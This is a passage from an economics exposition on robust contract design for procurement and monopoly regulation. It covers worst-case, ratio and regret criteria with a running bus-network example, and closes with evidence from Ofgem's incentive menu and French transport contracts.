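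A worst-case optimal contract can even have the buyer purchase more than the efficient quantity. Suppose the city offers a choice of 2 million kilometres for $4 million or 3 million for $5.5 million. Operators with costs below $1.50 take the larger order, though the efficient quantity for most of them is less than 3 million. The city's payoff is $2 million from either order. If the larger order were 3.2 million kilometres for $5.8 million, the city's payoff from those low-cost operators, and therefore its guarantee, would fall to $1.88 million. Mishra and colleagues show that an incentive-compatible contract has the largest guarantee if and only if the costliest supplier earns no rent and the buyer's payoff at every other cost is no lower than the guarantee. In Pavan's lecture slides, a continuum of contracts satisfies both conditions.

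This multiplicity is a defect of the criterion, because the tied contracts are not equally good. Suppose the city adds to its flat order a second option of 2.5 million kilometres for $4.75 million. An operator with a cost below $1.50 per kilometre accepts it, since it pays $1.50 for each additional kilometre. The additional kilometres are worth $875,000 to the city and cost it $750,000. The city therefore gets $2.125 million if the operator's cost is below $1.50 and still gets $2 million otherwise, but the maximin rule ranks the two contracts equally.

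Garrett's menu of a fixed price and reimbursement didn't have this problem, as no menu with the same guarantee weakly dominates it. In Garrett's model the buyer still averages over a trusted cost distribution, so every innate cost affects how she evaluates a menu. Here, the least favourable distribution puts all its probability on θ = 2. A buyer certain of that cost would be indifferent to the contract's terms for any other. The maximin buyer requires only that no other cost give a worse outcome, so whatever the city knows about low-cost operators goes unused.

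Any positive weight on the uniform distribution breaks the tie. As ε approaches 1, the smallest order m approaches 2, and the contract approaches a single member of the continuum. Mishra and colleagues reach the same contract by using the buyer's best guess to choose among the tied ones. Kambhampati breaks the tie with further beliefs about cost, and other theorists replace the payoff with a ratio or a measure of regret.

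Most buyers know more than this. Suppose the city also knows, say from an industry survey, that the average cost is $1.50. Its payoff under the Baron–Myerson contract is 2.5 − (θ − 1)², which falls faster and faster as cost rises, so the worst distribution with that average puts half the operators at $1 and half at $2. The contract then guarantees $2 million instead of $1.5 million. The contract with quantities 4.5 − 1.5θ, which was best when δ was between 1 and 2, guarantees $2.06 million, so the flat order no longer gives the best guarantee.

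Carroll surveys similar results for sellers. A monopolist that sells one object and knows only the average and an upper bound of the buyer's valuation should choose its price at random. A seller that knew the distribution would always set a single price, but randomising hedges against distributions under which a particular price would do badly. The city does not need to randomise because its valuation is concave, so the average of two quantities is worth at least as much to it as a coin toss between them. Carroll doubts that we learn much from such models beyond the value of hedging unless the form of the optimal contract has an economic interpretation. The minimum order arguably has one, since it removes a distortion that is worthwhile only if cheap operators exist.

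### Doubts about the value of the service

The worst case can be the lowest cost rather than the highest. Suppose the city may also have overestimated residents' demand for travel, which could be as low as 3 − p. Every kilometre would then be worth $1 less than the city thought. Under the Baron–Myerson contract, the city would still gain $0.5 million from the costliest operator, which runs 1 million kilometres, but it would lose $0.5 million on the cheapest, which runs 3 million. Under the contract that buys the efficient quantity for a demand of 4 − p, it would lose $1 million on the cheapest operator.

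Mishra and colleagues find that the most the buyer can guarantee itself in this situation is the efficient surplus when demand is lowest and cost is highest. For the buses this is $0.5 million, which the city can secure by ordering 1 million kilometres for $2 million. A buyer who doubts only the costs wants to order more from expensive suppliers than in Baron and Myerson's model, but doubting the value too gives it a reason to order less. Doubt about the value matters only if the buyer can't adjust the order after learning what the service is worth, or if adjusting would be too expensive.

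### What the supplier believes

The supplier may also be unsure about the distribution of costs in its industry, but this does not affect its choice under these contracts. An operator with θ = 1.5 can calculate its exact profit from each quantity and payment on the city's list without knowing how common its cost is. The incentive and participation conditions are therefore the same under every F, so the buyer can evaluate a contract under a new distribution without recalculating the supplier's choices.

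The supplier's beliefs do matter if its payment depends on something it doesn't know when it signs. Suppose an operator's cost is either $1 or $2 per kilometre, and an index of fuel prices will rise or fall after it signs. A high-cost operator thinks there is a 75% chance that the index will rise, and a low-cost operator thinks the chance is 25%. The city orders 2 million kilometres for $4 million from anyone who reports a high cost, and adds a compulsory bet that pays the operator $1 million if the index rises and costs it $3 million if the index falls. An honest high-cost operator expects to break even on the bet. A low-cost operator that reported a high cost would make $2 million on the kilometres but expect to lose $2 million on the bet, so it gains nothing by lying. The city can therefore buy the efficient quantity from either type without leaving it any rent.

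Carroll describes an auction with side bets of this kind, based on work by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, and says that nobody would expect to see it in practice. The buyer has to know exactly what each supplier believes, and the suppliers must be indifferent to risk. If both operators instead think the probability that the index rises could be anywhere between 40% and 60%, the low-cost operator will also take any bet that the high-cost operator is willing to take under all those probabilities, so the bet no longer deters anyone from lying.

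Lopomo and colleagues generalise this point. They give each type of agent a set of beliefs and require honesty to be the best policy under every belief in the set. In the ε-contamination case, the expected payoff from honesty under the reference belief must exceed that from each lie by at least ε/(1 − ε) times the most that the lie could gain over honesty in any state of the world. If ε is 5% and a lie could gain up to $19 million over honesty, the lie's expected payoff under the reference belief must be at least $1 million lower.

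Even a tiny ε can rule out many contracts when types form a continuum. An agent and its near neighbours usually have almost the same reference belief, so a small amount of contamination makes their sets of beliefs overlap. If the overlap is rich enough, the rent formula must hold in every state, not just on average. For the buses, this would mean that an operator's rent exceeds that of a higher-cost operator by the integral of q whether the index rises or falls, so the city couldn't use bets on the index to reduce rents. If quantities also fall as cost rises in every state, then truthful reporting is optimal in every state. The result doesn't apply to the two-cost example when ε is small, because the sets of beliefs around 25% and 75% don't overlap.

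The result also distinguishes between auction formats that standard theory treats as interchangeable. In a first-price procurement auction, the lowest bidder receives its own bid, so each firm must guess its rivals' bids. In a second-price auction, the winner receives the second-lowest bid, and a firm does best to bid its true cost whatever the others bid. Lopomo and colleagues, who state the result for sales, find that only the second-price auction survives when beliefs overlap fully. Their *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) considers a designer who tries to extract rents with bets, and shows that overlapping beliefs reduce the menu to a single contract.

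Agents may also have precise beliefs about each other that the designer doesn't know. Carroll reports a theorem by Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely that a seller who plans for the worst case about bidders' beliefs can do no better than an auction in which honest bidding is always each bidder's best strategy. The theorem needs a regularity condition on the distribution of valuations, and fails in some cases without it. Zhou (2025) extends it to a wider class of problems with payments.

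### Small errors in the model

A buyer who isn't ambiguity-averse may still worry that its model is slightly wrong. A small error in the distribution does little harm under the Baron–Myerson contract. The city's payoff lies between $1.5 million and $2.5 million whatever the operator's cost, so if the distribution misplaces 1% of the probability, the expected payoff is off by at most $10,000. This holds even if the error drastically changes the density f at some costs, and therefore the quantities the formula recommends.

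Other buyers and sellers can't count on this. Madarász and Prat (2017), in *Sellers with misspecified models*, show that even a slight error about agents' preferences can cause a large loss, which need not shrink as the model gets closer to the truth. Their working paper, *Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (2010), contains an example that is easy to put into numbers. A firm can produce a standard product and many tailored versions at no cost. Customers have positions between 0 and 2, all equally likely, and everyone values the standard product at $10. A customer at a position t above 1 values the version made for t at 10 + 4(t − 1) dollars. The customer's value for any other tailored version falls by $8 per unit of distance from t.

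A firm that knew all this would sell the standard product for $10 to the lower half of its customers and tailored versions for $12 on average to the upper half, and earn $11 per customer. Suppose it instead uses a slightly simplified model, in which customers exist only at positions 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. It prices each version at exactly what the customer in its model would pay, so the version for 1.50 costs $12. A real customer at 1.503 values that version at $11.988 and therefore buys the standard product. Practically every customer falls between grid points and does the same, so the firm earns $10 per customer, and it would earn no more with a grid a thousand times finer.

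The firm fails because its prices leave the modelled customers indifferent between two very different products, so a tiny error leads real customers to buy the wrong one. The profit rebate mentioned earlier prevents this. If the firm returns 2% of its profit on each sale, the standard product costs $9.80 and the version for 1.50 costs $11.76. The customer at 1.503 now gains $0.20 from the standard product and $0.228 from the version for 1.50, and so buys the latter. A uniform discount on all products would not have changed this choice. Madarász and Prat prove that any method that starts from the model's optimal menu and then adjusts the prices must include this kind of profit-sharing if the loss is to vanish as the model improves.

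The city's Baron–Myerson contract is safe from this failure. Each operator is nearly indifferent only between its own quantity and those meant for operators with similar costs, so an operator that makes the wrong choice still runs almost the right number of kilometres. Madarász and Prat note that temptations to choose an option meant for a very different type are typical when agents differ in more than one respect. A city that bought day and night services from an operator with a separate private cost for each could well face this problem.

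Even with one private cost, the city can end up with no buses if it slightly underestimates the highest possible cost. Both the Baron–Myerson contract and the flat order leave the costliest operator with no profit, so that operator refuses either one if its cost is $2.01 instead of $2. The $2 million guarantee therefore depends entirely on the top of the range, for which a buyer with few past contracts has the least evidence. The city can protect itself by paying a little more. A flat order at $2.05 per kilometre guarantees $1.9 million for any cost up to $2.05.

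## Contracts judged by ratio or regret instead of payoff

A contract's worst-case payoff is often determined by a state in which no contract could achieve much. Suppose the city knows no upper bound on the bus operator's cost. In the worst state, the service costs more than it is worth. Bergemann and colleagues point out that no contract can guarantee such a buyer more than zero, so every contract that pays at most the value of the service ties for the best worst-case payoff.

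Two other criteria compare the buyer's payoff in every state with what a fully informed buyer would get there. A city that knew the operator's cost would collect the whole efficient surplus, W. Let U be its payoff under an actual contract. Under the ratio criterion, the city chooses the contract whose lowest U/W across states is largest, and economists call that guaranteed fraction the competitive ratio. Under the regret criterion, it chooses the contract whose largest regret, W − U, is smallest. If the city gets $9 million where it could have had $18 million, its ratio is 50% and its regret is $9 million.

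*Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2023) treats these criteria as members of one family, in which the buyer maximises the lowest value of U − λW and needs no prior. At λ = 0 this is the worst-case payoff, and at λ = 1 it is regret with the sign reversed. The competitive ratio is the λ at which the best attainable value is zero.

### Paying a constant share of the value

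Bergemann and colleagues derive the ratio rule for a buyer with V(q) = q^σ/σ, where σ is between 0 and 1. This buyer's demand has a constant price elasticity of 1/(1 − σ), which rises with σ. The supplier's marginal cost θ is constant and can be any positive number.

Suppose the buyer pays a fraction z of V(q) for whatever quantity the supplier delivers. The supplier adds units until zq^(σ−1) = θ, so it delivers

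q = (z/θ)^(1/(1−σ)),

and the buyer keeps (1 − z)V(q). A fully informed buyer would order (1/θ)^(1/(1−σ)) and get a surplus of 1 − σ times the value of that order. Dividing one payoff by the other gives

U/W = (1 − z) z^(σ/(1−σ)) / (1 − σ).

The cost θ cancels out, so the buyer secures the same fraction whatever the cost. A higher z makes the supplier deliver more but leaves the buyer a smaller part of the value. The fraction is largest at z = σ, where it equals σ^(σ/(1−σ)).

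The city's first valuation of bus service, V(q) = 12√q, has this form with σ = 1/2, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect the ratio. The city therefore pays half the value, or 6√q million dollars for q million kilometres. The operator runs 9/θ² million kilometres, a quarter of the efficient quantity. The city keeps $18/θ million, half the efficient surplus of $36/θ million. The operator earns a quarter as profit, and the last quarter is lost because too few buses run. With θ = 2, for example, the city pays $9 million for 2.25 million kilometres worth $18 million.

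The guaranteed fraction is close to 1 when σ is close to 0, and falls towards 1/e (about 37%) as σ approaches 1. The buyer and supplier together always get at least 2/e (about 74%) of the efficient surplus.

### Why no other contract guarantees as much

Suppose the share of the value that the buyer pays falls as quantity rises. Delivering one more unit then lowers the share paid on all the earlier units, so the supplier gains less from the extra unit than that share of its value. Some supplier will stop at a quantity where the share is falling. If the buyer had paid that quantity's share at every quantity, this supplier would have delivered more, and the buyer would have kept the same fraction of a larger value. But a constant share secures at most σ^(σ/(1−σ)), so a falling share secures less.

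A share that rises with quantity avoids this problem, but it can't exceed 1, so it must level off at very large quantities. It must also level off at very small ones. At both ends, the contract performs almost like one with a constant share. It therefore falls short for suppliers with extremely low or extremely high costs unless the share is σ at both ends, which would mean it never rises. Pavan explains this in terms of scale, since any other payment rule performs better at some quantities than at others, and the worst-case cost leads to a quantity at which it performs badly.

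A second proof uses the least favourable distribution. Let F(θ) = (θ/θ₁)^a for costs between 0 and θ₁. Then F/f is θ/a, and the virtual cost is θ(1 + a)/a. If a = σ/(1 − σ), the virtual cost is θ/σ, so a buyer who believed this distribution would buy until σ times the value of the last unit equalled θ. A supplier that receives the share σ stops at the same quantity. The Bayesian optimum differs from the constant share only by a fixed deduction, which leaves the highest-cost supplier with no profit and shrinks to zero as θ₁ grows.

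For the buses, a is 1 and the distribution is uniform from zero upwards. The average efficient surplus would be infinite at exactly this value, so Bergemann and colleagues let a approach the value from above. In the limit, even a buyer who knew the distribution would get only σ^(σ/(1−σ)) of the average efficient surplus, so no contract can guarantee a larger share.

Both proofs rely on extreme costs. If the city is sure that θ is between $1 and $2, the constant share is a poor choice, as this table shows for V(q) = 12√q.

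| Contract | Share of efficient surplus at $0.10 per km | At $1 | At $2 | At $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the value | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Flat order: 9 million km for $18 million | 5% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Bayesian optimum for uniform costs from $1 to $2 | 7% | 67% | 89% | 0% |
| Best ratio for costs from $1 to $2 | 8% | 77% | 77% | 0% |

Between $1 and $2, the flat order, which is worst-case optimal, never gives the city less than the constant share does. If costs are uniform over that range, the city gets an average of $19.8 million from the Bayesian optimum, $18 million from the flat order and $12.5 million from the constant share. The constant share is better when the cost is far outside the range. An operator with a cost of $4 refuses the other three contracts. An operator with a cost of 10 cents could have created a surplus of $360 million, but those contracts give the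 city less than $30 million.

### Suppliers with some cheap capacity

Costs need not be proportional to quantity. If the buyer admits every cost function that never falls or flattens out as output grows, the worst supplier for a constant-share contract is one that can deliver its first units for nothing. Bergemann and colleagues show that its cost is zero up to the quantity it chooses to deliver and rises at a constant rate after that. The free units don't change the buyer's payoff, but they make the efficient surplus larger. The guaranteed fraction becomes

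(1 − z) / ((1 − σ) z^(−σ/(1−σ)) + σz),

and the best contract is again a constant share, with z chosen to maximise this expression. At σ = 1/2, the best share and the guaranteed fraction both equal √2 − 1, or about 41%.

An operator might be able to run 1 million kilometres with idle buses at no cost but have to spend $2.49 on each further kilometre. If the city pays 41% of the value, the operator stops at 1 million kilometres. The city pays $4.97 million for service worth $12 million and keeps $7.03 million. The efficient quantity is 5.83 million kilometres, which would yield a surplus of $16.97 million. If the city paid half the value instead, it would still be sure of 40% of the efficient surplus, so choosing the wrong one of these two shares makes little difference.

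The difference matters more when demand is very sensitive to price. As σ approaches 1, the buyer must pay almost the full value, because a lower share would make the supplier deliver far too little. With proportional costs, the efficient surplus is then also a small part of the value, and the buyer can secure 37% of that surplus. A supplier with free capacity can create a surplus nearly as large as the value and keep almost all of it, so the guarantee falls to zero. For every σ, the guarantee is within 0.16 of 1 − σ.

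At σ = 1/2, the buyer can raise its average guarantee from 41% to 46% by randomising. It pays half the value with a probability of about 68% and otherwise draws a smaller share at random. The 46% also applies to a buyer that has a prior over all these cost functions but finds the Bayesian optimum too complicated to compute. If it chooses the best constant share under its prior, it gets at least 46% of what the optimum would yield.

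A regulator that values the supplier's profit should pay more. If the regulator counts a dollar of profit as 50 cents, the best share at σ = 1/2 is 62% of the value, and the regulator secures 62% of the efficient surplus. If it counts profit in full, it pays the entire value and secures all of the efficient surplus.

### Regret in pricing

Bergemann and Schlag (2008), in *Pricing without Priors*, applied minimax regret to a seller who has one object and knows only the range of the buyer's valuation. Suppose the valuation is between $0 and $100. At a price of $50, the seller's regret is largest, at about $50, when the buyer values the object at $100 but pays $50, or values it just below $50 and buys nothing. Any other fixed price makes one of these regrets larger.

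The seller can do better by drawing the price p at random from between $36.80 (100/e) and $100, with a density of 1/p. A buyer with a valuation v above $36.80 then pays v − 36.80 on average, so the seller's regret is $36.80. A buyer with a lower valuation never buys, so the regret equals that valuation, which is at most $36.80. Bergemann and Schlag, in *Robust Monopoly Pricing*, went on to compare regret with worst-case payoff for a seller who believes that the true distribution of valuations is close to a known one.

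### A regulator who knows neither demand nor cost

Guo and Shmaya (2025), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, apply regret to Baron and Myerson's problem, but with a regulator who knows neither the firm's costs nor demand. Suppose a bus company sells annual passes to a town of 1 million residents. The regulator knows only that no resident values a pass at more than $100. The company knows demand and its costs, which can include a fixed cost. It chooses how many passes to sell and at what price. The regulator sees the price and the number sold, and can tax or subsidise the company according to a rule announced in advance.

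The regulator gives profit a weight α, as Baron and Myerson's does. With full information it would leave the company no profit and get the whole efficient surplus, whatever α is. Its regret is therefore

regret = lost surplus + (1 − α) × profit.

Surplus is lost if the company sells too few passes, but also if it sells passes that cost more than residents value them. Regret thus has three sources: profit, underproduction and overproduction. Guo and Shmaya's policy has an instrument for each, and pays the company

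ρ(q, p) = min(qk, qp + s)

for q passes sold at a price p. The company never receives more than k per pass, which limits its profit. If it charges less than k, a subsidy makes up the difference, so it has a reason to serve residents who can't pay much. The total subsidy can't exceed s, and this limits overproduction: a company will lose money on a pass only if a subsidy covers the loss, so the waste can't exceed the subsidy.

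Two possible markets determine k. In both, all residents value the pass at $100. If the company has no costs, it earns k per pass, and regret is (1 − α)k per resident. If it has a fixed cost of k per resident, it has nothing to gain from operating, and the town loses 100 − k per resident. Raising k increases the first regret and reduces the second, and the two are equal at k = 100/(2 − α).

| Value of a dollar of profit (α) | Revenue cap per pass | Cap on total subsidy | Largest regret |
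|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | none needed | $50 million |
| 0.5 | $66.70 | $33.3 million | $33.3 million |
| 1 | $100 | $20.6 million | $20.6 million |

At α = 0 the regulator cares only about consumers and needs no subsidy. The policy is equivalent to a price cap at half the highest valuation. Guo and Shmaya give this as another reason price caps are popular, besides their simplicity and the incentive they give firms to cut costs. Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, derive a similar policy in a Bayesian model. Their regulator cannot pay subsidies, and under certain conditions its best policy is to leave low prices untaxed and tax higher prices at increasing rates.

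At α = 1, only inefficiency causes regret, and profit does not. Without regulation, the company might sell only to the 37% of residents who value a pass at $100, even if passes cost nothing to provide and the other residents would pay somewhat less. This could waste up to $36.8 million. Under the optimal policy, a company that charges $60 receives a $40 subsidy per pass until the total subsidy reaches $20.6 million, at about 515,000 passes. The company therefore gains from serving many more residents, and the largest possible loss falls to $20.6 million.

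Guo and Shmaya use Spain's guaranteed price for solar electricity to illustrate the danger of leaving out the last instrument. The guarantee attracted heavy investment around 2007–2009 and led to payments of up to $26.4 billion, after which the government suspended it. Their model assumes that raising public money is costless, which matters when the policy involves a subsidy but not when a price cap alone is optimal.

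They also do not consider randomised policies. In markets where everyone values the pass at $100 and the company has only a fixed cost, the regulator faces Bergemann and Schlag's pricing problem, with 100 − k in place of the price. At α = 0, a randomly drawn cap would therefore reduce the largest regret in these markets from $50 million to $36.8 million.

### When the regulator knows demand

If the regulator knows the demand curve, as in Baron and Myerson's model, it learns nothing new from the price. The three instruments then reduce to one payment rule, under which the firm receives a share 1/(2 − α) of the gross value V(q) of what it delivers. The firm never overproduces, because it is paid no more than a unit's value and would lose money on any unit that costs more than that.

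With the city's second valuation, in which demand is 4 − p, the most that bus service can be worth is $8 million, at 4 million kilometres. A city that gives profit no weight pays half the value. Let q be the quantity the operator chooses and q* the efficient one, and let C be any cost function. Since the operator prefers q,

V(q)/2 − C(q) ≥ V(q*)/2 − C(q*).

The city's regret is V(q*) − C(q*) − V(q)/2. By the inequality, this is at most V(q*)/2 − C(q), which can't exceed half of $8 million, or $4 million.

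No other rule without randomisation does better. If the most the city would pay under a rule is $4 million or more, an operator without costs makes at least $4 million in profit. If the most it would pay is less than $4 million, an operator with a fixed cost of $4 million and no other costs stays away, and the city loses a surplus of $4 million.

| Contract (demand 4 − p) | Largest regret if θ is between $1 and $2 | Largest regret if any cost function is possible |
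|---|---|---|
| Half of the value | $2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Flat order: 2 million km for $4 million | $2.5 million | $6.0 million |
| Bayesian optimum for uniform costs | $2.0 million | $5.5 million |
| Least regret for θ between $1 and $2 | $1.3 million | $4.8 million |

The flat order causes no regret when the operator's cost is $2 per kilometre, but a lot when costs are low, because the city then buys too little and overpays. Paying half the value does badly when costs are high. An operator with a cost of $2 per kilometre runs no buses, although 2 million kilometres would have created a surplus of $2 million.

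Pavan notes that the ratio and regret criteria both lead to a constant share of the value. Under the ratio criterion, the share depends mainly on how sensitive demand is to price, while under the regret criterion it depends only on the weight given to profit. Both shares equal one half in the bus examples by coincidence. Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro also arrived at one half in 1978, when they showed that an equal split of the crop is the best sharecropping contract under a ratio criterion.

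### Objections and replies

A buyer who minimises regret can switch from one contract to another because of a third that it doesn't choose. Suppose the bus operator's cost is $1 per kilometre if fuel is cheap and $2 if it is expensive, and the city can choose between two contracts. The flat order for 2 million kilometres at $4 million gives the city $2 million in either case. An order for 3 million kilometres at $3 million gives the city $4.5 million if fuel is cheap and nothing if fuel is expensive, because the operator then refuses. The city's largest regret, measured against the better contract in each case, is $2.5 million with the flat order and $2 million with the larger order, so it chooses the larger order.

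Now a tram company makes an offer that is worth $3 million to the city if fuel is expensive and nothing if it is cheap. The larger order's regret rises to $3 million, while the flat order's stays at $2.5 million. The city switches to the flat order and still doesn't buy the tram. A Bayesian buyer or one that maximises the worst-case payoff would never do this. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023), also by Guo and Shmaya, cites work by John Milnor and Jörg Stoye for the axioms a decision maker must accept to justify minimax regret.

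The objection has less force in Guo and Shmaya's regulation model, where the benchmark is the efficient surplus rather than the best contract on a list. Demand and cost determine this surplus, so considering another contract cannot change it, although a new technology could. The earlier version, *Robust Monopoly Regulation* (Guo and Shmaya, 2019), also gives Leonard Savage's argument for minimizing the largest regret. If the members of a committee have the same aims but disagree about probabilities, none of them will consider a policy with a small largest regret a serious mistake.

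The ratio criterion has a different defect. It ignores how much money is at stake. With V(q) = 12√q, paying half the value loses the city $180 million if a kilometre costs 10 cents and $180,000 if it costs $100. Under the ratio criterion these losses are equally bad, and a slightly lower fraction in the second case can't be traded for a much higher one in the first. Bergemann and colleagues reply that agencies write one policy for purchases of every size, so they need a rule that works equally well at every scale. This is a good reason for an agency with thousands of small contracts, but a weak one for a city with a single bus network. Regret has the opposite bias. It gives the most weight to states where the most can be lost, so minimizing it may sacrifice small but worthwhile purchases.

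Both criteria also depend on which costs the buyer considers possible. For the buses, the best guaranteed fraction is 77% if θ is between $1 and $2, 50% if θ can be any positive number and 41% if the operator may have free capacity. Guo and Shmaya's policy partly avoids this dependence, because their lower bound on regret uses only firms whose sole cost is a fixed cost. The policy therefore remains optimal for a regulator who knows, for instance, that the firm has a fixed cost and a constant marginal cost, but not how large they are. Guo and Shmaya leave open what a regulator who knows something about the size of those costs should do.

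Bergemann and colleagues argue that the ratio criterion is at least safer than worst-case payoff, which can lose its whole guarantee if the buyer overlooks a slightly costlier supplier. The buyer can set the constant share without estimating anything about supply, but its guarantee depends on the form of demand. Under constant elasticity, the first units are worth so much that every supplier delivers something. If demand is 4 − p, the first kilometre is worth only $4, and an operator with a cost of $3 per kilometre delivers nothing if paid half the value. Any constant share below 1 excludes some operators that could create a surplus, so it guarantees the city none of the efficient surplus. The city could still secure a quarter of that surplus by paying 4q − q² million dollars for q million kilometres, up to 2 million. This payment is a larger share of the value for small quantities than for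 large ones.

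## What contracts in use, estimates and experiments show

Every contract described so far requires the buyer to know something, whether the cost distribution F, the disutility of effort ψ or just the highest possible cost. Most of the evidence on how much buyers can know, and on whether suppliers respond to incentives as the theory assumes, comes from bus networks, construction and energy regulation.

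### Fixed prices and reimbursement in practice

In 1995, 62% of urban transport networks in France had fixed-price contracts and 25% had cost-plus contracts, under which the city reimburses the operator's costs and adds a set fee. Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002), in *Incentive regulatory policies*, add that almost all contracts were cost-plus in the 1970s and about 60% were in the 1980s. Cities switched to fixed prices because operating costs kept rising and a 1982 law had made them fully responsible for local transport. Cost-plus contracts are also common between private firms. Barbosa (2009), in *Free-Riding in Procurement Design*, cites Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis's finding that 43% of private building contracts in the United States are cost-plus.

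Laffont and Tirole's menu would also lead to a mixture of contracts, with low-cost suppliers choosing fixed prices and high-cost ones choosing reimbursement. But the French mixture arose differently, because each city had a single contract with its operator and renewed it automatically until 1993. Over nine years, only 1.1% of the arrangements changed from one type to the other. The type of contract an operator had is therefore no evidence of its costs.

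Economists have several other explanations for cost-plus contracts. Bajari and Tadelis argue that they are easier to renegotiate when plans change, so they suit complicated buildings. In later work on French transport, Gagnepain and Ivaldi point to local politics, including how much weight a city's politicians give to workers and shareholders. Barbosa attributes them to free-riding between cities. If a bus company in Lyon learns a cheaper way to repair vehicles, it can use the method in Nice too. Lyon would bear the whole cost of a strong incentive but get only part of the benefit, so it offers a weaker one.

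These explanations lead to opposite advice. Bajari and Tadelis want the US government to drop rules that push its agencies towards fixed prices, but Barbosa finds that such rules can benefit buyers if one contractor serves enough of them. None of the explanations depends on whether the buyer knows F or ψ, so a contract's popularity is poor evidence for either the benchmark or its robust variants.

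### A regulator that offered a menu

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, did offer its suppliers a menu. It limits how much the companies that own gas pipes and power lines can collect from customers. Under its information quality incentive (IQI), each company submitted a forecast of its spending. The forecast determined what share of any saving or overrun the company would bear, and also a fixed reward or penalty. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) contains the menu for transmission companies. These are the terms for a company whose costs Ofgem itself estimates at £100 million:

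| Company's forecast (£m) | Share of savings and overruns | Reward if it spends £100m (£m) | Reward if it spends £110m (£m) | Reward if it spends £120m (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 2.50 | −2.50 | −7.50 |
| 110 | 47.5% | 2.38 | −2.38 | −7.13 |
| 120 | 45% | 2.00 | −2.50 | −7.00 |
| 130 | 42.5% | 1.38 | −2.88 | −7.13 |
| 140 | 40% | 0.50 | −3.50 | −7.50 |

A company does best by forecasting what it expects to spend. For example, a company that expects to spend £120 million loses £7 million if it forecasts that amount, but £7.5 million if it forecasts £100 million or £140 million. As in Laffont and Tirole's menu, each row is a linear contract, and the rows are tangents to a convex curve.

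A company does best to report honestly under any such curve, whatever its disutility of effort and whatever the distribution of costs. Ofgem could therefore run the menu without knowing F or ψ, though it would have needed both to find the best curve. The shares in its menu range only from 40% to 50%, so in practice the IQI was close to a single cost-sharing contract. Under the optimal menu, by contrast, the lowest-cost supplier bears its entire cost.

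The IQI also gave companies very little incentive to forecast accurately. A company that expected to spend £100 million lost only £125,000 by forecasting £110 million. If the higher forecast led Ofgem to raise its own estimate by £250,000, the company would gain about £130,000, which more than covered the loss. The theory rules this out by assuming that the buyer fixes the menu before the supplier reports anything.

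By 2018, Ofgem had found that companies' forecasts were systematically higher than their expected spending, by as much as 23% in one group of companies. It acknowledged that genuine savings could explain part of the gap. But an accurate forecast would have included any savings the company expected, so either the savings were unexpected or the companies had exaggerated their forecasts.

Ofgem considered a stronger version of the menu, with shares from 80% for very low forecasts to 20% for very high ones. A company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million would have lost £2 million compared with an accurate forecast, instead of £0.3 million under the existing menu for gas distribution. But a fairly small disagreement with Ofgem's estimate could have led to a severe penalty at the outset. British Gas, which pays the network companies to carry its energy, had already appealed against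 Ofgem's adjustment to the fixed rewards and won in part. According to *Electricity distribution*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, the ruling cut the companies' revenue by about £105 million.

Ofgem replaced the menu with a simpler rule, under which a company's share of overruns depends on how confidently Ofgem can estimate its costs. In an example from 2018, a company bears 50% of overruns on costs that Ofgem can estimate independently and none of the overruns on other costs. If its budget contains £600 million of the first kind and £400 million of the second, its overall share is 30%. Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-ED2 framework decision* describes the adoption of this approach for electricity distribution, along with a separate reward for good business plans. Ofgem's *RIIO-ED2 Final Determinations Impact Assessment* (2022) justifies the strength of the incentives by the sector's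 "considerable information asymmetry and uncertainty".

Companies still ask for more than Ofgem thinks they need. Oxera (2025) calculates that Ofgem, in its latest settlement, allowed 85% of the baseline spending companies had requested. The rewards and penalties for business plans changed the return on equity by at most 0.12 percentage points.

Ofgem's current rule fits Laffont and Tirole's model, where a buyer demands less effort if the range of possible costs is wide relative to the possible gain from effort. In that case, a buyer who offers only a fixed price and reimbursement, as in Garrett's robust menu, should also rely less on the fixed price. Ofgem's behaviour is therefore consistent with both the optimal menu and Garrett's.

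### Bus networks in France

To find out how suppliers respond to incentives, researchers need to separate the suppliers' effort from their innate costs. Gagnepain and Ivaldi do so by comparing the two types of contract in French cities. Their annual data cover 59 networks from 1985 to 1993, in cities of more than 100,000 people except Paris, Lyon and Marseille. Labour makes up 57% of operating costs, and they assume that the operator knows better than the city how efficiently its staff work.

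Following the theory, Gagnepain and Ivaldi assume that operators exert no effort under cost-plus contracts and the efficient amount under fixed-price contracts. After allowing for wages, network size and other observable differences, they can therefore infer an operator's innate inefficiency from its costs under a cost-plus contract. If innate inefficiency is equally common under both contracts, any remaining difference in costs between the contracts must be due to effort.

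In the raw data, average costs are 30% higher under fixed-price contracts because the networks differ in scale. For a network of average size that faces average wages and other prices, the estimated cost is about 4% lower under a fixed price.

This estimate assumes that cities did not systematically give one type of contract to less efficient operators. Gagnepain and Ivaldi report a test that finds no significant difference, but the likelihoods they publish seem to imply one. Over 531 observations, letting the two groups differ improves the fit enough to give a test statistic of about 7.4, above the threshold of 6 for significance at the 5% level. The operators with fixed prices appear to be innately less efficient, with an average inefficiency of 0.30 against 0.21 for the others. If so, the 4% probably understates the effect of effort, because it compares worse operators under fixed prices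 with better ones under cost-plus contracts.

Gagnepain and Ivaldi then compare the actual contracts with two optimal ones, one for a city that knows only the estimated distribution of inefficiency and one for a city that knows its own operator's inefficiency. The table shows the estimated gain in social welfare from switching to each optimal contract, for five of the 14 cities they list.

| City | Actual contract | Gain if the city knows only the distribution (million francs) | Gain if the city knows its operator's inefficiency (million francs) |
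|---|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux | Cost-plus | 24.8 | 32.9 |
| Rennes | Cost-plus | 7.4 | 11.2 |
| Cannes | Cost-plus | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Toulouse | Fixed price | −3.2 | 6.2 |
| Lille | Fixed price | −11.5 | 0.0 |

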